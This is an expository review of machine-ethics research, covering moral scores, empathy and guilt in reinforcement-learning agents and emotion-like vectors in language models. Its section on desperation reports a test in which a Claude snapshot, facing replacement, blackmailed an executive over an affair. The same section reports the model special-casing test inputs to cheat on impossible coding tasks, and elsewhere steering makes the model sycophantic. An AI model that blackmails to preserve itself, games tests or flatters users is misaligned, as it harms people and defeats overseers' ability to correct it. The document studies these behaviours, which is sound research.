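Reactions also depend on how researchers ask for them. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, presented traffic dilemmas as either simple drawings or 3D animations. People who saw the animations gave more weight to physical harm and vulnerability and less to damage to the car. The formats differed in color, movement and detail, so the experiment cannot show which of these caused the difference. The result makes it harder to treat virtual reality as a way of removing bias, because nobody has established which format shows people's real values. Gros (2026), in *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles*, concludes from several experiments that immersive formats encourage people to reason about outcomes. If so, better simulations could push the augmented utility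 function back toward the traditional, outcome-based one.

Regular updating deals with slow changes in opinion, but not with conflicts within a person. Participants in the car experiment often described favoring the young over the old as ethically problematic, yet age influenced their choices. A designer has to decide whether to copy what they said or what they chose. People will also continue to disagree with one another. Gros (2024) concedes that complete agreement is unrealistic and would have regulators review the public's answers for compliance with laws and ethical guidelines.

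More troublingly, someone could change people's reactions to fit the machine. Aliman and Kester suggest making the function more varied and people's moral judgments less varied. The method they have in mind is benign. If everyone enjoyed a high level of well-being, people's experiences and surroundings would become more alike, and their moral views might converge. But publicity or habit could also narrow the range of people's reactions. A company whose care robots strap patients into bed could stop the practice, or it could show the public reassuring films about restraint before the next update. If society judges the function by how satisfied people are with the robots, either approach could count as an improvement.

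## Agents trained with moral scores, empathy or guilt

Augmented utilitarianism tries to include people's reactions in the function that a machine maximizes, but many machines learn from a much cruder signal. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error how much numerical reward to expect from each action in each situation. After training, it usually takes the action with the highest expected reward, even if that action could cause harm that whoever set the rewards never considered. Researchers have tried to correct such agents by adding scores for immorality, concern for another agent's payoff, and guilt.

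### A conscience for text adventures

In a text adventure, the player reads a description of a scene, types a command and earns points for progress. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, studied 25 games by Infocom, a 1980s games company. Students spent six months reading over 400,000 lines of source code and rating harmful actions from 1 to 3 for severity. Theft was rated 2 and murder 3. When experts played these games for the highest score, about 17% of the actions that earned points were immoral. One game rewards the player for killing a lizard gruesomely, and another gives no points for helping an old man.

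The researchers then gave their agents an artificial conscience, a separate model that scores each available action for immorality and lowers the reward that the agent expects from it. The conscience was a language model trained on short descriptions of everyday conduct and people's judgments of them. To score an action, the program writes it as a sentence that begins with "I". Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, give the example of a customer who cannot afford a book. Returning it to the shelf scores −1, and smuggling it out of the shop scores +2. If a score passes a threshold, the program subtracts a fixed penalty:

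adjusted value = expected reward − penalty

In the table, the threshold is 0, and the expected rewards and the smaller penalty are invented.

| Action | Immorality score | Expected reward | With a penalty of 3 | With a penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return the book | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Smuggle it out | +2 | 6 | 3 | −4 |

The agent still steals with a penalty of 3 but not with 10. Hendrycks and colleagues used 10, so although the penalty is formally a weight, in these games it effectively banned any action the conscience flagged.

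The conscience reduced harm per game, weighted by severity, by 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90. The agents' progress hardly changed, from 3.68% of the available score to 3.64%. Subtracting a penalty proportional to the immorality score, without a threshold, did worse on both measures, with harm at 2.42 and progress at 3.08%, because the model's small errors about harmless actions affected every choice. A cutoff can therefore work better than a graded penalty when the conscience is unreliable.

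The conscience was unreliable, getting only 63.4% of a hard set of moral questions right. When the researchers replaced it with their own markings of the source code, harm fell to 0.13. When they punished the agent after each immoral act instead of lowering its expectations beforehand, harm was 1.26 even with perfect markings. Punishment afterwards can take an action's consequences into account, but the agent has to do the harm first.

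None of the agents got far in the games, so it is less impressive that behaving better didn't appear to hurt their performance. The experts who finished the games did harm scored at 14.12 per game, even though they avoided most unnecessary harm. Finishing therefore seems to require some wrongdoing, and an agent that completes under 4% of a game rarely has to choose between winning and behaving well.

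This conscience also scored the action without its context. It would probably flag "I push the man off the bridge" but probably not "I press the button", even if the button opens a trapdoor under the same man. It would then share the main weakness of a stored aversion to pushing.

### Points and harm in newer tests

Pan and colleagues published a harder test, MACHIAVELLI, in 2023. It consists of 134 games in which the player picks from a list of actions, and the labels cover deception, killing, power-seeking and other harms. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, reran the artificial conscience on ten of these games and compared it with a newer method. Their method leaves the trained agent alone and adjusts its choices as it plays. Separate classifiers estimate whether each action involves a particular kind of wrong, and the program mixes their preferences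 with the agent's:

final probability = (1 − α) × agent's probability + α × classifier's probability

Suppose the agent would steal the book with probability 0.8, and the classifier, which favors returning it, gives stealing 0.1. If α is 0.5, the agent steals with probability 0.45. The classifier's score therefore acts as a weight, making theft less likely without ruling it out.

The table gives points as a percentage of those available. An agent that chooses at random sets the level of 100 for violations.

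| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on reward alone | 29.7 | 162 | 162 | 142 |
| Trained with a conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 102 | 98 |
| Adjusted during play, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 101 | 79 |
| Adjusted during play, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 50 | 65 |

The conscience lowered the agent's score by about 7% and removed most of the extra harm that training on reward had caused, though the agent still did slightly more harm than one choosing at random. Adjustment during play lowered the score much more. At α = 0.5 the agent lost nearly half the points for a similar total of violations, and at α = 1 it scored no better than chance. This newer method is better at suppressing one chosen kind of wrong. The last two columns show the results of aiming it at killing or at deception, and at full strength it cut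 killing by more than two-thirds.

Training an agent to avoid one kind of wrong can lead it to commit more of another. Mujtaba and colleagues found that deception and spying tended to rise as killing and physical harm fell, probably because the games often offer lying as the alternative to murder. Most people would accept that trade-off, but a designer who looked only at the killing score would not know that deception had increased.

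Swoboda and Lauwaert noted that in the original 2023 results, the agent with a conscience did worse than the ordinary one on deception, betrayal and trespassing. They suspected the conscience's training examples did not clearly mark white lies as wrong. In the rerun, Mujtaba and colleagues did not measure betrayal, but deception and trespassing both fell, so the weakness may have depended on the choice of games.

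They also reversed the classifiers' preferences and applied them to the agents trained with a conscience, which raised killing and deception almost to the level of the agents trained on reward alone. They present this as a way to undo the training when it was mistaken, but someone who wanted a ruthless agent could use it too.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports a better trade-off between violations and reward, using a different method in a single game. Violations fell from 30% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of its reward.

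### Caring about the other player

An agent can also count another's gains and losses partly as its own. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, tested this in simulations. Active inference is a theory of how agents perceive and act by minimizing a quantity called free energy. In these simulations, it mostly comes down to choosing the move with the best value:

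value = (1 − λ) × own payoff + λ × partner's payoff

The number λ sets how much the agent cares, from 0 for pure selfishness to 1 for pure altruism. The agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each choosing whether to cooperate in every round. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

Caring a little has an odd effect. With λ at 0.3, the values for a single round are as follows.

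| Partner's move | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3 | 3.5 |
| Defects | 1.5 | 1 |

This agent defects when its partner cooperates and cooperates when its partner defects. When it cooperates with a defector, it gives up only 1 point and the defector gains 4, whereas when it cooperates with a cooperator, it gives up 2 points and the partner gains only 3. If λ is above 0.4, the agent prefers to cooperate whatever its partner does. The simulations roughly matched this arithmetic. When both agents had the same λ, they cooperated with each other in 20% of rounds at 0.3, 53% at 0.4 and 99% at 0.7.

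Agents that learned to predict their partners but did not care about them (λ = 0) never settled into cooperation, whereas pairs with the same ability and a λ of 0.6 cooperated in 95% of rounds. Foresight helped when the partner responded to the agent's moves. At a λ of 0.3, planning two rounds instead of one raised cooperation from 47% to 95% against a partner that copied the agent's previous move.

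Agents with fixed empathy are easy to exploit. An agent with an empathy weight (λ) of 0.6 kept cooperating with a selfish partner and earned 4.99 points less per round than the partner did, when the largest possible gap is 5. It could learn that its partner always defected, but this didn't change its behavior because its empathy was fixed.

These worlds are very small, with two agents, two moves and usually 100 rounds. Albarracin and colleagues say they model concern for another's welfare, not the sharing of feelings. At a λ of 0.5, the agent maximizes the two players' total payoff, which is the utilitarian criterion for a society of two. Empathy of this kind can turn a selfish agent into a utilitarian one, but an agent can't use it to recognize cases where a utilitarian calculation goes wrong. In the footbridge case, for example, an agent that cared equally about everyone would push the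 man.

### Shared responses to distress

Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, looked for something closer to shared feeling. Mirror neurons are brain cells that fire both when an animal acts and when it sees another animal do the same thing. Wyrick trained small neural networks to play a game called Frog and Toad, in which two characters hop along a strip of ground and lose energy on rough terrain. The networks had one to three hidden layers of 5 to 50 artificial neurons each. A character that runs out of energy is stuck, and because the scene moves on only when both advance, its partner is soon stuck too. Either character can give up one unit of energy so the other gains two.

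For each artificial neuron, Wyrick measured how much its activity rose when Frog, the network's own character, was in distress, and how much it rose when Toad was. The neuron's score is the smaller of the two increases, so it scores well only if it responds to both characters' distress. A network's index is the average of its neurons' scores. The published examples of strong networks score about 0.012, and the weak ones score between 0.0003 and 0.0005. Some networks therefore developed shared responses, and Wyrick traced connections from these responses to the decision to help.

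It is doubtful that this is the beginning of empathy. The networks learned from labels rather than reward. Wyrick wrote a function that labeled the best move in about six million game states, including when to help, and the networks learned to reproduce those labels. The game's code also represents distress in either character as 9, in place of the 4 or 5 for ordinary hopping, so a neuron that merely added up these inputs could respond to both characters' distress. A purely selfish player would help as well, because Frog needs Toad in order to move. A better test would put a stranded Toad in a game that Frog could win alone.

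### One person's distress and another's turn

Neither world contains a third party, so neither can show what happens when concern for one individual conflicts with fairness to others. Wyrick draws on psychological research to note that sharing another's feelings can lead to bias and favoritism toward one's own group, and that deliberately taking other people's perspectives can reduce this.

Suppose a clinic's robot has one appointment left. Rosa is next in line and would gain 6 units of welfare from it. Leo arrived later and would gain 5, but he is crying in front of the robot. If the robot gives Leo a weight of 0.6 because of his visible distress and Rosa a weight of 0.3, it scores the appointment at 5 × 0.6 = 3 for Leo and 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 for Rosa. The robot gives the appointment to Leo, although Rosa was first and would gain more from it.

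Giving them equal weights corrects this choice but does not make the robot fair. If Leo stood to gain 7, the robot would let him jump the line, because the calculation leaves out Rosa's earlier arrival. Some people would approve if his need were urgent, but few would accept it for a trivial difference. A designer who wants the robot to respect turns has to represent them separately, because no setting of the empathy weights can account for them.

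### When guilt spreads

Guilt can make an agent's concern for its partner depend on how the partner behaves. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) studies guilt with evolutionary game theory, in which agents have fixed strategies and tend to copy the strategies of more successful agents. The agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by c and raises its partner's by b. A guilt-prone agent defects in the first round and takes a payoff penalty for guilt. Some of these agents then switch to cooperation, while others take the penalty and keep defecting.

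The most important difference between guilt-prone agents is whether they feel guilty regardless of what their partner feels or only if their partner feels guilty too. The second kind has to observe its partner, which adds an observation cost. The table applies the model's rules over ten rounds, with b = 2, c = 1, a guilt cost of 1 and an observation cost of 0.1. Both guilt-prone agents in the table switch to cooperation once they feel guilty.

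| Agent | Total with a partner like itself | Total against a constant defector | Defector's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always feels guilty | 8 | −10 | 18 |
| Feels guilty only if its partner does | 7.9 | −1 | 0 |

An agent with unconditional guilt loses some of its payoff after its first defection, then cooperates nine times with a partner that never cooperates. An agent whose guilt depends on its partner's guilt detects none in the defector, so its own guilt isn't triggered and it keeps defecting. It loses only the payoff deducted for observing its partner.

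Only conditional guilt can therefore spread in a population where anyone can meet anyone. Its advantage is unstable, however. Once most agents have conditional guilt, those that always feel guilty do slightly better because they avoid the payoff loss from observation. They become common, defectors exploit them, and conditional guilt then has the advantage again. Guilt also has to reduce an agent's payoff by roughly as much as cooperating does. If it reduces the payoff much less, agents do better to feel guilty and go on defecting. If it reduces the payoff much more, agents that always cooperate gain on the guilt-prone ones, and defectors then exploit those cooperators.

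The result changes when agents interact only with their neighbors on a network. Cimpeanu and colleagues placed 900 agents on a grid, where each played only its four neighbors, and 1,000 agents on a network in which a few had very many connections. Guilt-prone agents could form clusters that met few defectors. Even unconditional guilt survived in some conditions, and it became common on the network with highly connected agents when cooperation brought a large benefit.

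A manufacturer can build guilt into an agent without waiting for it to evolve, but the evolutionary result still matters if owners copy whichever agents earn most. A trading agent with unconditional guilt might lose money until its owner replaced it. Conditional guilt, which an agent feels only if the other party also shows guilt, suits trading agents much better than care robots. A patient with dementia who hits out may show no guilt afterwards, and a robot that therefore felt none about hurting him would be dangerous. Arkin's guilt variable, despite its faults, responded to harm to civilians regardless of how they felt about the robot.

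The game also labels defection as wrong for every agent. Guilt changes what the agents do about defection, but it does not help them recognize a wrong that nobody has labeled.

### A shield made of reasons

Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, propose a design without affect. They object that moral rewards require treating the moral quality of an action as a quantity, and that an agent trained on them cannot properly justify what it does. Their agent learns its ordinary task from rewards, but a "shield" removes any action that conflicts with its moral obligations.

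The example is a robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot walks into someone on the bridge, it knocks that person in. The shield starts with two rules:

- If a person is on the bridge, wait.
- If a person is drowning, rescue them.

At each step, the program checks which facts are present and which rules they trigger. If two obligations conflict, the one with higher priority wins. If neither has priority, the program picks one at random. It then allows only the actions that fit the remaining obligations.

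The robot can learn these rules from a "moral judge", who tells it what it should have done and why. Suppose it walks past a drowning man because it has only the first rule. The judge says it should have rescued him because he was drowning, and the robot adds the second rule. Baum and colleagues left testing to later work. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a first prototype, with a simple program as the judge. In simulated bridge worlds, the prototype learned its obligations from feedback and acted on them. The tests also revealed limitations in the design, and Dargasz discusses how it neglects consequences and their probabilities.

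The hard case comes when one person is drowning on the far side and another is standing on the bridge. Baum and colleagues give rescue the higher priority, so the robot may knock the second person into the water to reach the first. Dargasz argues that this is morally justifiable because the robot acts on good reasons. Many people would probably be appalled, especially if the robot could not then save both. People disliked the idea of Joe pushing a man aside to reach a switch, even though he was saving five lives.

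The other designs would handle the case differently. An artificial conscience would probably flag the push, and the first person would drown. An agent that cared equally about both people would push if it expected to pull them both out in time. Guilt would come only after the push and might prevent the next one. The shield's mistake would be the easiest of the four to find and correct, because the judge can see which priority led to the push and reverse that priority. But a shield based on explicit reasons can allow the kind of act that an artificial conscience is meant to flag.

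Experiments provide little basis for choosing between these designs. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviewed research up to the start of 2024 and found that experimenters generally compared their ethical agents with agents that had no ethics, rather than with rival approaches. Dargasz did compare the prototype with an agent trained on separate moral and practical rewards, but only in the bridge world.

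### Is a moral classifier a kind of affect?

By a broad definition, the artificial conscience already has affect, because its score marks how bad an action is without giving reasons. Swoboda and Lauwaert add that the labels it learned from reflect people's intuitions and emotional responses, not an ethical theory. If emotion produced many of those labels, the classifier indirectly copies emotional reactions.

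The classifier is a poor candidate for an emotion, though. It has no goals that an event could frustrate and no state that lasts beyond the sentence it has just scored. It also learned from verdicts, and someone who reached the same verdicts by careful reasoning would have supplied the same labels. Mikhail could accept every verdict while denying that feeling had anything to do with it. This hardly matters for a flag, because if the classifier predicts what people will reject, a designer gains nothing by computing guilt or empathy first and deriving the flag from that.

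A single score loses information that explicit reasons keep. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, point out that reasons come in different kinds, whereas rewards are numbers that a program can always add up. In their example, someone breaks a promise to meet a friend for dinner in order to save a drowning child. Saving the child is clearly right, but the promise still matters, and it explains why the person feels a need to apologize. An agent that has only a total score cannot tell that it owes anyone an apology, but an agent that keeps a list of outweighed reasons could, even without any guilt.

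A classifier that scores actions beforehand also doesn't learn from their results. It will rate "I give him his medicine" as harmless every morning, even if the medicine makes the patient ill. A guilt variable that responded to his illness could make the robot hesitate the next day, but it wouldn't identify what had gone wrong. A moral judge could also stop the robot, and could give the patient's allergy as the reason.

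## Emotion-like states in language models

Designers deliberately built or trained every signal described so far, but nobody set out to give a large language model anything like fear or guilt. Such a model learns to predict text and can then work as an assistant. It will better predict what frightened or guilty people write next if it keeps track of their emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this tracking inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so they could read and alter the model's internal activity.

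### Extracting a vector for fear

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called activations. An emotion vector is a direction in the space of these activations that corresponds to an emotion concept. Researchers can measure how strongly the activations point in that direction and can also push them further along it.

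Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 emotion words, such as "calm", "guilty" and "desperate". They had the model write short stories about a character who felt each emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. The instructions banned the emotion word and its synonyms, so the stories had to convey fear through what the character did, thought or said. The researchers then extracted the vectors in three steps:

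1. They ran the stories through the model and averaged its activity over each one, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
2. They averaged the results for all 1,200 stories about an emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions.
3. They recorded the model's activity on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the main ways in which it varied, and removed those patterns from every vector.

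Suppose the model's activity consisted of only three numbers. It averages (4, 1, 3) on stories about fear and (1, 1, 2) on stories about all emotions, so the difference is (3, 0, 1). If the third number also varies a lot in neutral text, perhaps with how formal the writing is, the researchers remove it and keep (3, 0, 0). A new text that produces (2, 5, 1) then measures 2 in the direction of fear. To strengthen fear, the researchers use a method called steering, in which they add more of the vector while the model is running, for example turning (2, 5, 1) into (4, 5, 1). A steering strength of 0.05 means the added vector is a twentieth of the typical length of the model's activity.

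The existence of 171 emotion vectors proves little, because the same method would produce vectors for many other concepts, including hunger. Tests of what increases a vector's activation, and of what changes when someone strengthens it, are more informative.

### Fear that rises with the dose

The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* describes a test in which researchers changed only the amount of Tylenol a user mentioned taking. As the dose rose from 500 to 16,000 milligrams, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. In another version, the user felt great because the pain had gone and wanted help getting more Tylenol. The "terrified" vector was more active at 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000. The user sounded equally cheerful in both cases, so mood alone does not explain the difference. The difference also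 appeared mainly in the later layers, after the model had combined the number with the rest of the message.

Harmful requests can activate the "angry" vector. In one test scenario, a user asked how to increase engagement among young, low-income players who spent heavily on a mobile game's chance-based features. The vector was active while the model reasoned about the harm to these players, somewhat less active when it refused, and much less active when it offered other help. This resembles a moral emotion because the anger concerns a wrong done to somebody else. But the researchers found this example by searching more than 6,000 test scenarios for the highest activations, so it shows that exploitation can activate the vector, but not how often this happens or how many harmful requests fail to activate it.

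It also does not show that anger caused the refusal. The model might have classified the request as harmful first, and the anger might have followed from that classification, just as Mikhail thinks people judge the push before they feel horror.

An experiment on preferences gives better evidence that emotion-like states affect a model's choices. The researchers offered the model 64 activities in pairs and converted its choices into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Activities that raised the "hostile" vector tended to have low ratings (r = −0.74). When the researchers strengthened that vector while the model read about an activity, the activity's rating fell by an average of 303 points. On the chess scale, an activity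 that had won half its comparisons would then win about 15%. Strengthening the "blissful" vector raised ratings by 212 points.

In these choices, the vectors shifted the model's preferences by an amount that depended on the emotion. Across the 35 vectors tested, those most strongly correlated with preference also changed it most.

The emotion concepts seem to come largely from human writing, but developers had some influence on the model's preferences. Before its training as an assistant, the model had mostly the same preferences but was less averse to unsafe and misaligned activities. Part of its aversion to helping with fraud, for example, comes from later training.

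### Desperation and blackmail

Other emotion vectors pushed the model toward actions that people would reject. In one test, the model acts as Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns that another AI system will soon replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed Kyle in 22% of runs. The researchers used an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the finished model recognized the test so readily that it didn't blackmail anyone. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often the released model would do this, but they can still show what influenced the snapshot.

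The researchers also gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. In one, it had to add up a list of 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second, about five times as fast as Python's built-in function. The test lists happened to be regular sequences, so a program could pass by checking a few numbers and applying a formula, but it would give wrong answers for many other lists. The table gives the results for both tests at a steering strength of 0.05.

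| Change to the model's activity | Blackmailed Kyle | Cheated on the adding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers strongly suppressed "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they strongly amplified it. The effects are large, and suppressing and amplifying "desperate" moved cheating in opposite directions, so they are hard to dismiss as random damage to the model.

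Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so an emotion's effect on blackmail does not depend simply on whether the emotion is pleasant. A small increase in "angry" led to more blackmail, but a large one led to less, because the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

Suppressing "nervous" produced the most suggestive result for moral decision-making. The model blackmailed more often and expressed few moral reservations. Without steering, it usually showed some concern about the ethics of blackmail even when it went ahead. This is a little like the patients with ventromedial damage, who had lost some of their emotional response and approved of more harmful acts. The comparison is loose, since steering may have changed the whole personality the model was portraying and not only its hesitation.

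Making a model calmer can prevent blackmail, but it can also make the model worse at telling a vulnerable person the truth. Strengthening "calm", "happy" or "loving" made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. One user believed that his paintings predicted the future. Normally, the model politely suggested coincidence and proposed a way to test the belief. With "loving" strengthened, it told him that his art connected past, present and future. With "calm" suppressed, it swore at him and told him he was having a mental breakdown.

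### Joy, remorse and a purebred puppy

Steering changes an emotion concept inside the model. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, instead added emotions to the situations the models judged. In one situation, someone buys a purebred puppy from a breeder rather than adopting one from a shelter. The buyer feels joy in the positive version and remorse in the negative version.

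Saim and Jiang took 4,678 situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing ones that divided moral opinion. For each situation, GPT-5.1 picked one positive and one negative emotion from a list of twelve and wrote new versions of it. Seven models then rated every version from 1 (a clear moral violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable or praiseworthy).

A second test used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in groups of two reasonable and two unreasonable claims. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it is your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. All four claims in a group received the same pair of emotions. Saim and Jiang counted how often an emotion reversed the order, giving the unreasonable claims a higher average rating than the reasonable ones.

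| Judge | Average shift, positive emotion | Average shift, negative emotion | Orderings reversed, positive / negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |
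| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 | not tested |

Positive emotions generally raised the ratings, and negative ones often lowered them. Ratings shifted most in the two smallest models and barely changed on average in GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash. Stronger models have appeared since then, so the headline figures of +1.21 and −1.15 probably overstate the problem for the best current systems.

Averages can also hide large changes in individual ratings. Llama-3.1-8B's average shift under negative emotions was only −0.52, but more than a fifth of its ratings moved by three points or more. Gemini-3-Flash rarely reversed an ordering, yet negative emotions narrowed the gap between reasonable and unreasonable claims in 58% of the groups.

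Some emotions had the opposite effect from what their pleasantness would suggest. Remorse, though unpleasant, made acts more acceptable, presumably because someone who feels remorse has recognized a wrong. Relief made acts less acceptable even though it is pleasant. Saim and Jiang suggest that relief implies the narrator had expected trouble and so knew the act was questionable.

They conclude that people don't show the models' systematic shifts. The evidence is thin, because only four people took part and they rated just 100 of the situations. One showed the typical pattern, with higher ratings for positive emotions and lower ones for negative emotions. Another gave much higher ratings when the narrator felt bad, by an average of 0.85 points. These four people therefore also responded to the emotions, but in no common direction.

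### What the emotion is about

Whether an emotion should influence a judgment depends on what caused it. Integral affect, such as horror at the push, can carry information about the act, but incidental affect, such as disgust at a foul smell, should not change the judgment.

Saim and Jiang describe the emotions they add as not directly tied to the act, which would make any shift in judgment a distortion. That description fits some of their sentences better than others. One template begins with "out of", as in "out of compassion", which gives the narrator's motive, and remorse is by definition about the act. If a father says he cut his daughter off from the internet out of fear, his motive is relevant, and a sensible judge might well be more lenient.

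The reversed orderings are harder to defend. All four claims in a group came with the same emotions, so joy could reasonably raise or lower all the ratings together. But joy gives no reason to think that someone deserves dinner more for cheating on a boyfriend than for having an anniversary.

The same distinction helps explain why Claude's fear looked useful and its desperation did not. The dangerous dose raised the "afraid" vector, and the model needed to consider the dose before answering. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector rose as the model reasoned about its own predicament. That predicament is irrelevant to whether blackmailing Kyle is wrong, but strengthening the vector made blackmail more likely. When researchers steer the model, they add the emotion themselves, so it doesn't come from anything in the situation.

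A designer can't separate useful emotions from harmful ones by name. Fear for a user who has taken an overdose should make an assistant more careful, and fear of being replaced might make it more dangerous, but both could activate the same "afraid" vector. The model also uses the same vectors for the emotions of the user, the assistant and characters in stories. It has partly separate directions for the current speaker's emotion and the other person's, but a high reading on either doesn't show what the emotion is about.

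### Cues that models miss

Models can also give too little weight to emotion. Saim and Jiang cite a 2025 experiment by Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen, who gave models everyday dilemmas from the same Reddit forum. The models overlooked emotional cues that human raters relied on in their verdicts.

The two results are compatible if models react too strongly to named emotions and too weakly to those a reader has to infer. Saim and Jiang put a word such as "joy" or "remorse" into a single sentence. In an ordinary post, a widower might mention that he has not opened his wife's wardrobe for three years, then ask whether he was wrong to shout at the niece who borrowed a coat from it. He never says he is grieving, but most readers would know and probably make some allowance for him.

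Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors respond to emotions that a text only implies. The "sad" vector became more active when a user wrote that a dog had died that morning after fourteen years, without mentioning any feeling. A model might therefore represent the widower's grief without using it in the verdict. Measuring the vectors and the verdicts on the same posts would show where the information gets lost, but nobody has done this yet.

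This means that a language model used as a flag could err in both directions. It might excuse a cruel act because the person describing it claims to have acted out of love, or condemn a forgivable one because the description leaves out the distress behind it. The first weakness is easy to exploit, since anyone can add such a claim to a request.

### The same directions in other models

Two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, have similar emotion vectors. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, used the same 171 words, with nine stories for each. They found the direction along which the vectors differed most and compared each emotion's position on it with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotion is. The best correlations were 0.83 for Gemma and 0.76 for Apertus, close to the 0.81 that Sofroniew and colleagues reported for Claude.

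The match was weaker for arousal, the difference between intense emotions such as rage and quiet ones such as nostalgia. Claude's correlation was 0.66. The smaller models reached at most 0.45 with stories written by Gemma and 0.21 with stories written by Apertus. The results therefore depend partly on which model wrote the stories.

The models also differed in where the pattern appeared. In Apertus it was almost absent from the first half of the layers and then rose sharply, whereas in Gemma it peaked early and faded. A monitor built for one model might therefore not work at the same relative depth in the other.

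These results make it unlikely that emotion vectors are peculiar to Claude. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) examines the question in a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant. A base model is a good choice because Sofroniew and colleagues believe models acquire most of their emotion concepts before assistant training.

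However, the arrangement of the vectors is the least surprising part of the original findings. Sofroniew and colleagues expected even a simple program for representing word meanings to place joy near excitement and far from grief. The important claim is that desperation makes a model more likely to cheat or blackmail. Van der Ben and colleagues did not steer their models, so their work does not extend the evidence for this claim beyond Claude.

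### A concept of fear, or fear?

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", by which they mean patterns of expression and behavior modeled on those of people under the influence of an emotion. They don't claim that Claude feels anything. Their experiments don't settle whether such patterns amount to a character.

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, 2026) think that even the functional claim goes too far, though not because Claude lacks a racing heart or conscious feelings. They see the main functions of emotions as interpreting a situation and reorganizing how the whole system processes information in response.

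Goldenberg and Gross find partial support for the first. Claude evaluates the context of a conversation and represents its emotional significance, somewhat as a person does in appraisal. But brain research has not found a consistent pattern for each emotion. Fear looks different in different people, and even in the same person on different occasions. So a single, reliable vector for fear looks to them more like knowledge of what the word means than like a state of fear.

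This warning about the word "emotion" is fair, but the consistency may come partly from the method. Each vector is an average over 1,200 stories, and an average yields one direction however much the stories differ. If half the stories about fear produced the activity (4, 0) and the other half (0, 4), the average would be (2, 2), a pattern that none of them produced. Finding a fear vector therefore doesn't show that fear takes the same form in Claude every time.

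Goldenberg and Gross call the evidence on the second function mixed, though most of their points count against it. When a person is afraid, attention narrows, decisions speed up and the body prepares to act, and these changes last until the danger has passed. Claude's vectors influence what it writes, but so does everything else in the conversation. They add that the structure of the computation stays fixed, with no narrowing of attention and no lasting change in how the model weighs new information.

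Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a signal that would track a character's emotion throughout a conversation, even when that emotion wasn't relevant to the next few words. They trained a classifier that identified hidden or unexpressed emotions in test dialogues far better than chance, but on ordinary documents it mostly picked out passages with little emotional content. The emotion vectors they trust are local, representing whichever emotion matters for the text that comes next. Unlike a brain, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) can look back at earlier parts of a conversation whenever it needs them, so Claude might still behave consistently without a lasting signal.

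The claim about attention goes further than the evidence. A transformer uses its internal activity to calculate how much to draw on each earlier token, so strengthening "desperate" could change which parts of the emails influence the next step. Sofroniew and colleagues didn't report testing this, and Goldenberg and Gross offer no measurements. An experiment could compare what the model attends to with and without steering. Goldenberg and Gross say they would accept that a language model has emotions if its emotion-like states produced sustained changes across several kinds of processing. They already accept that a frightened crowd has a collective emotion, although the crowd has no single body.

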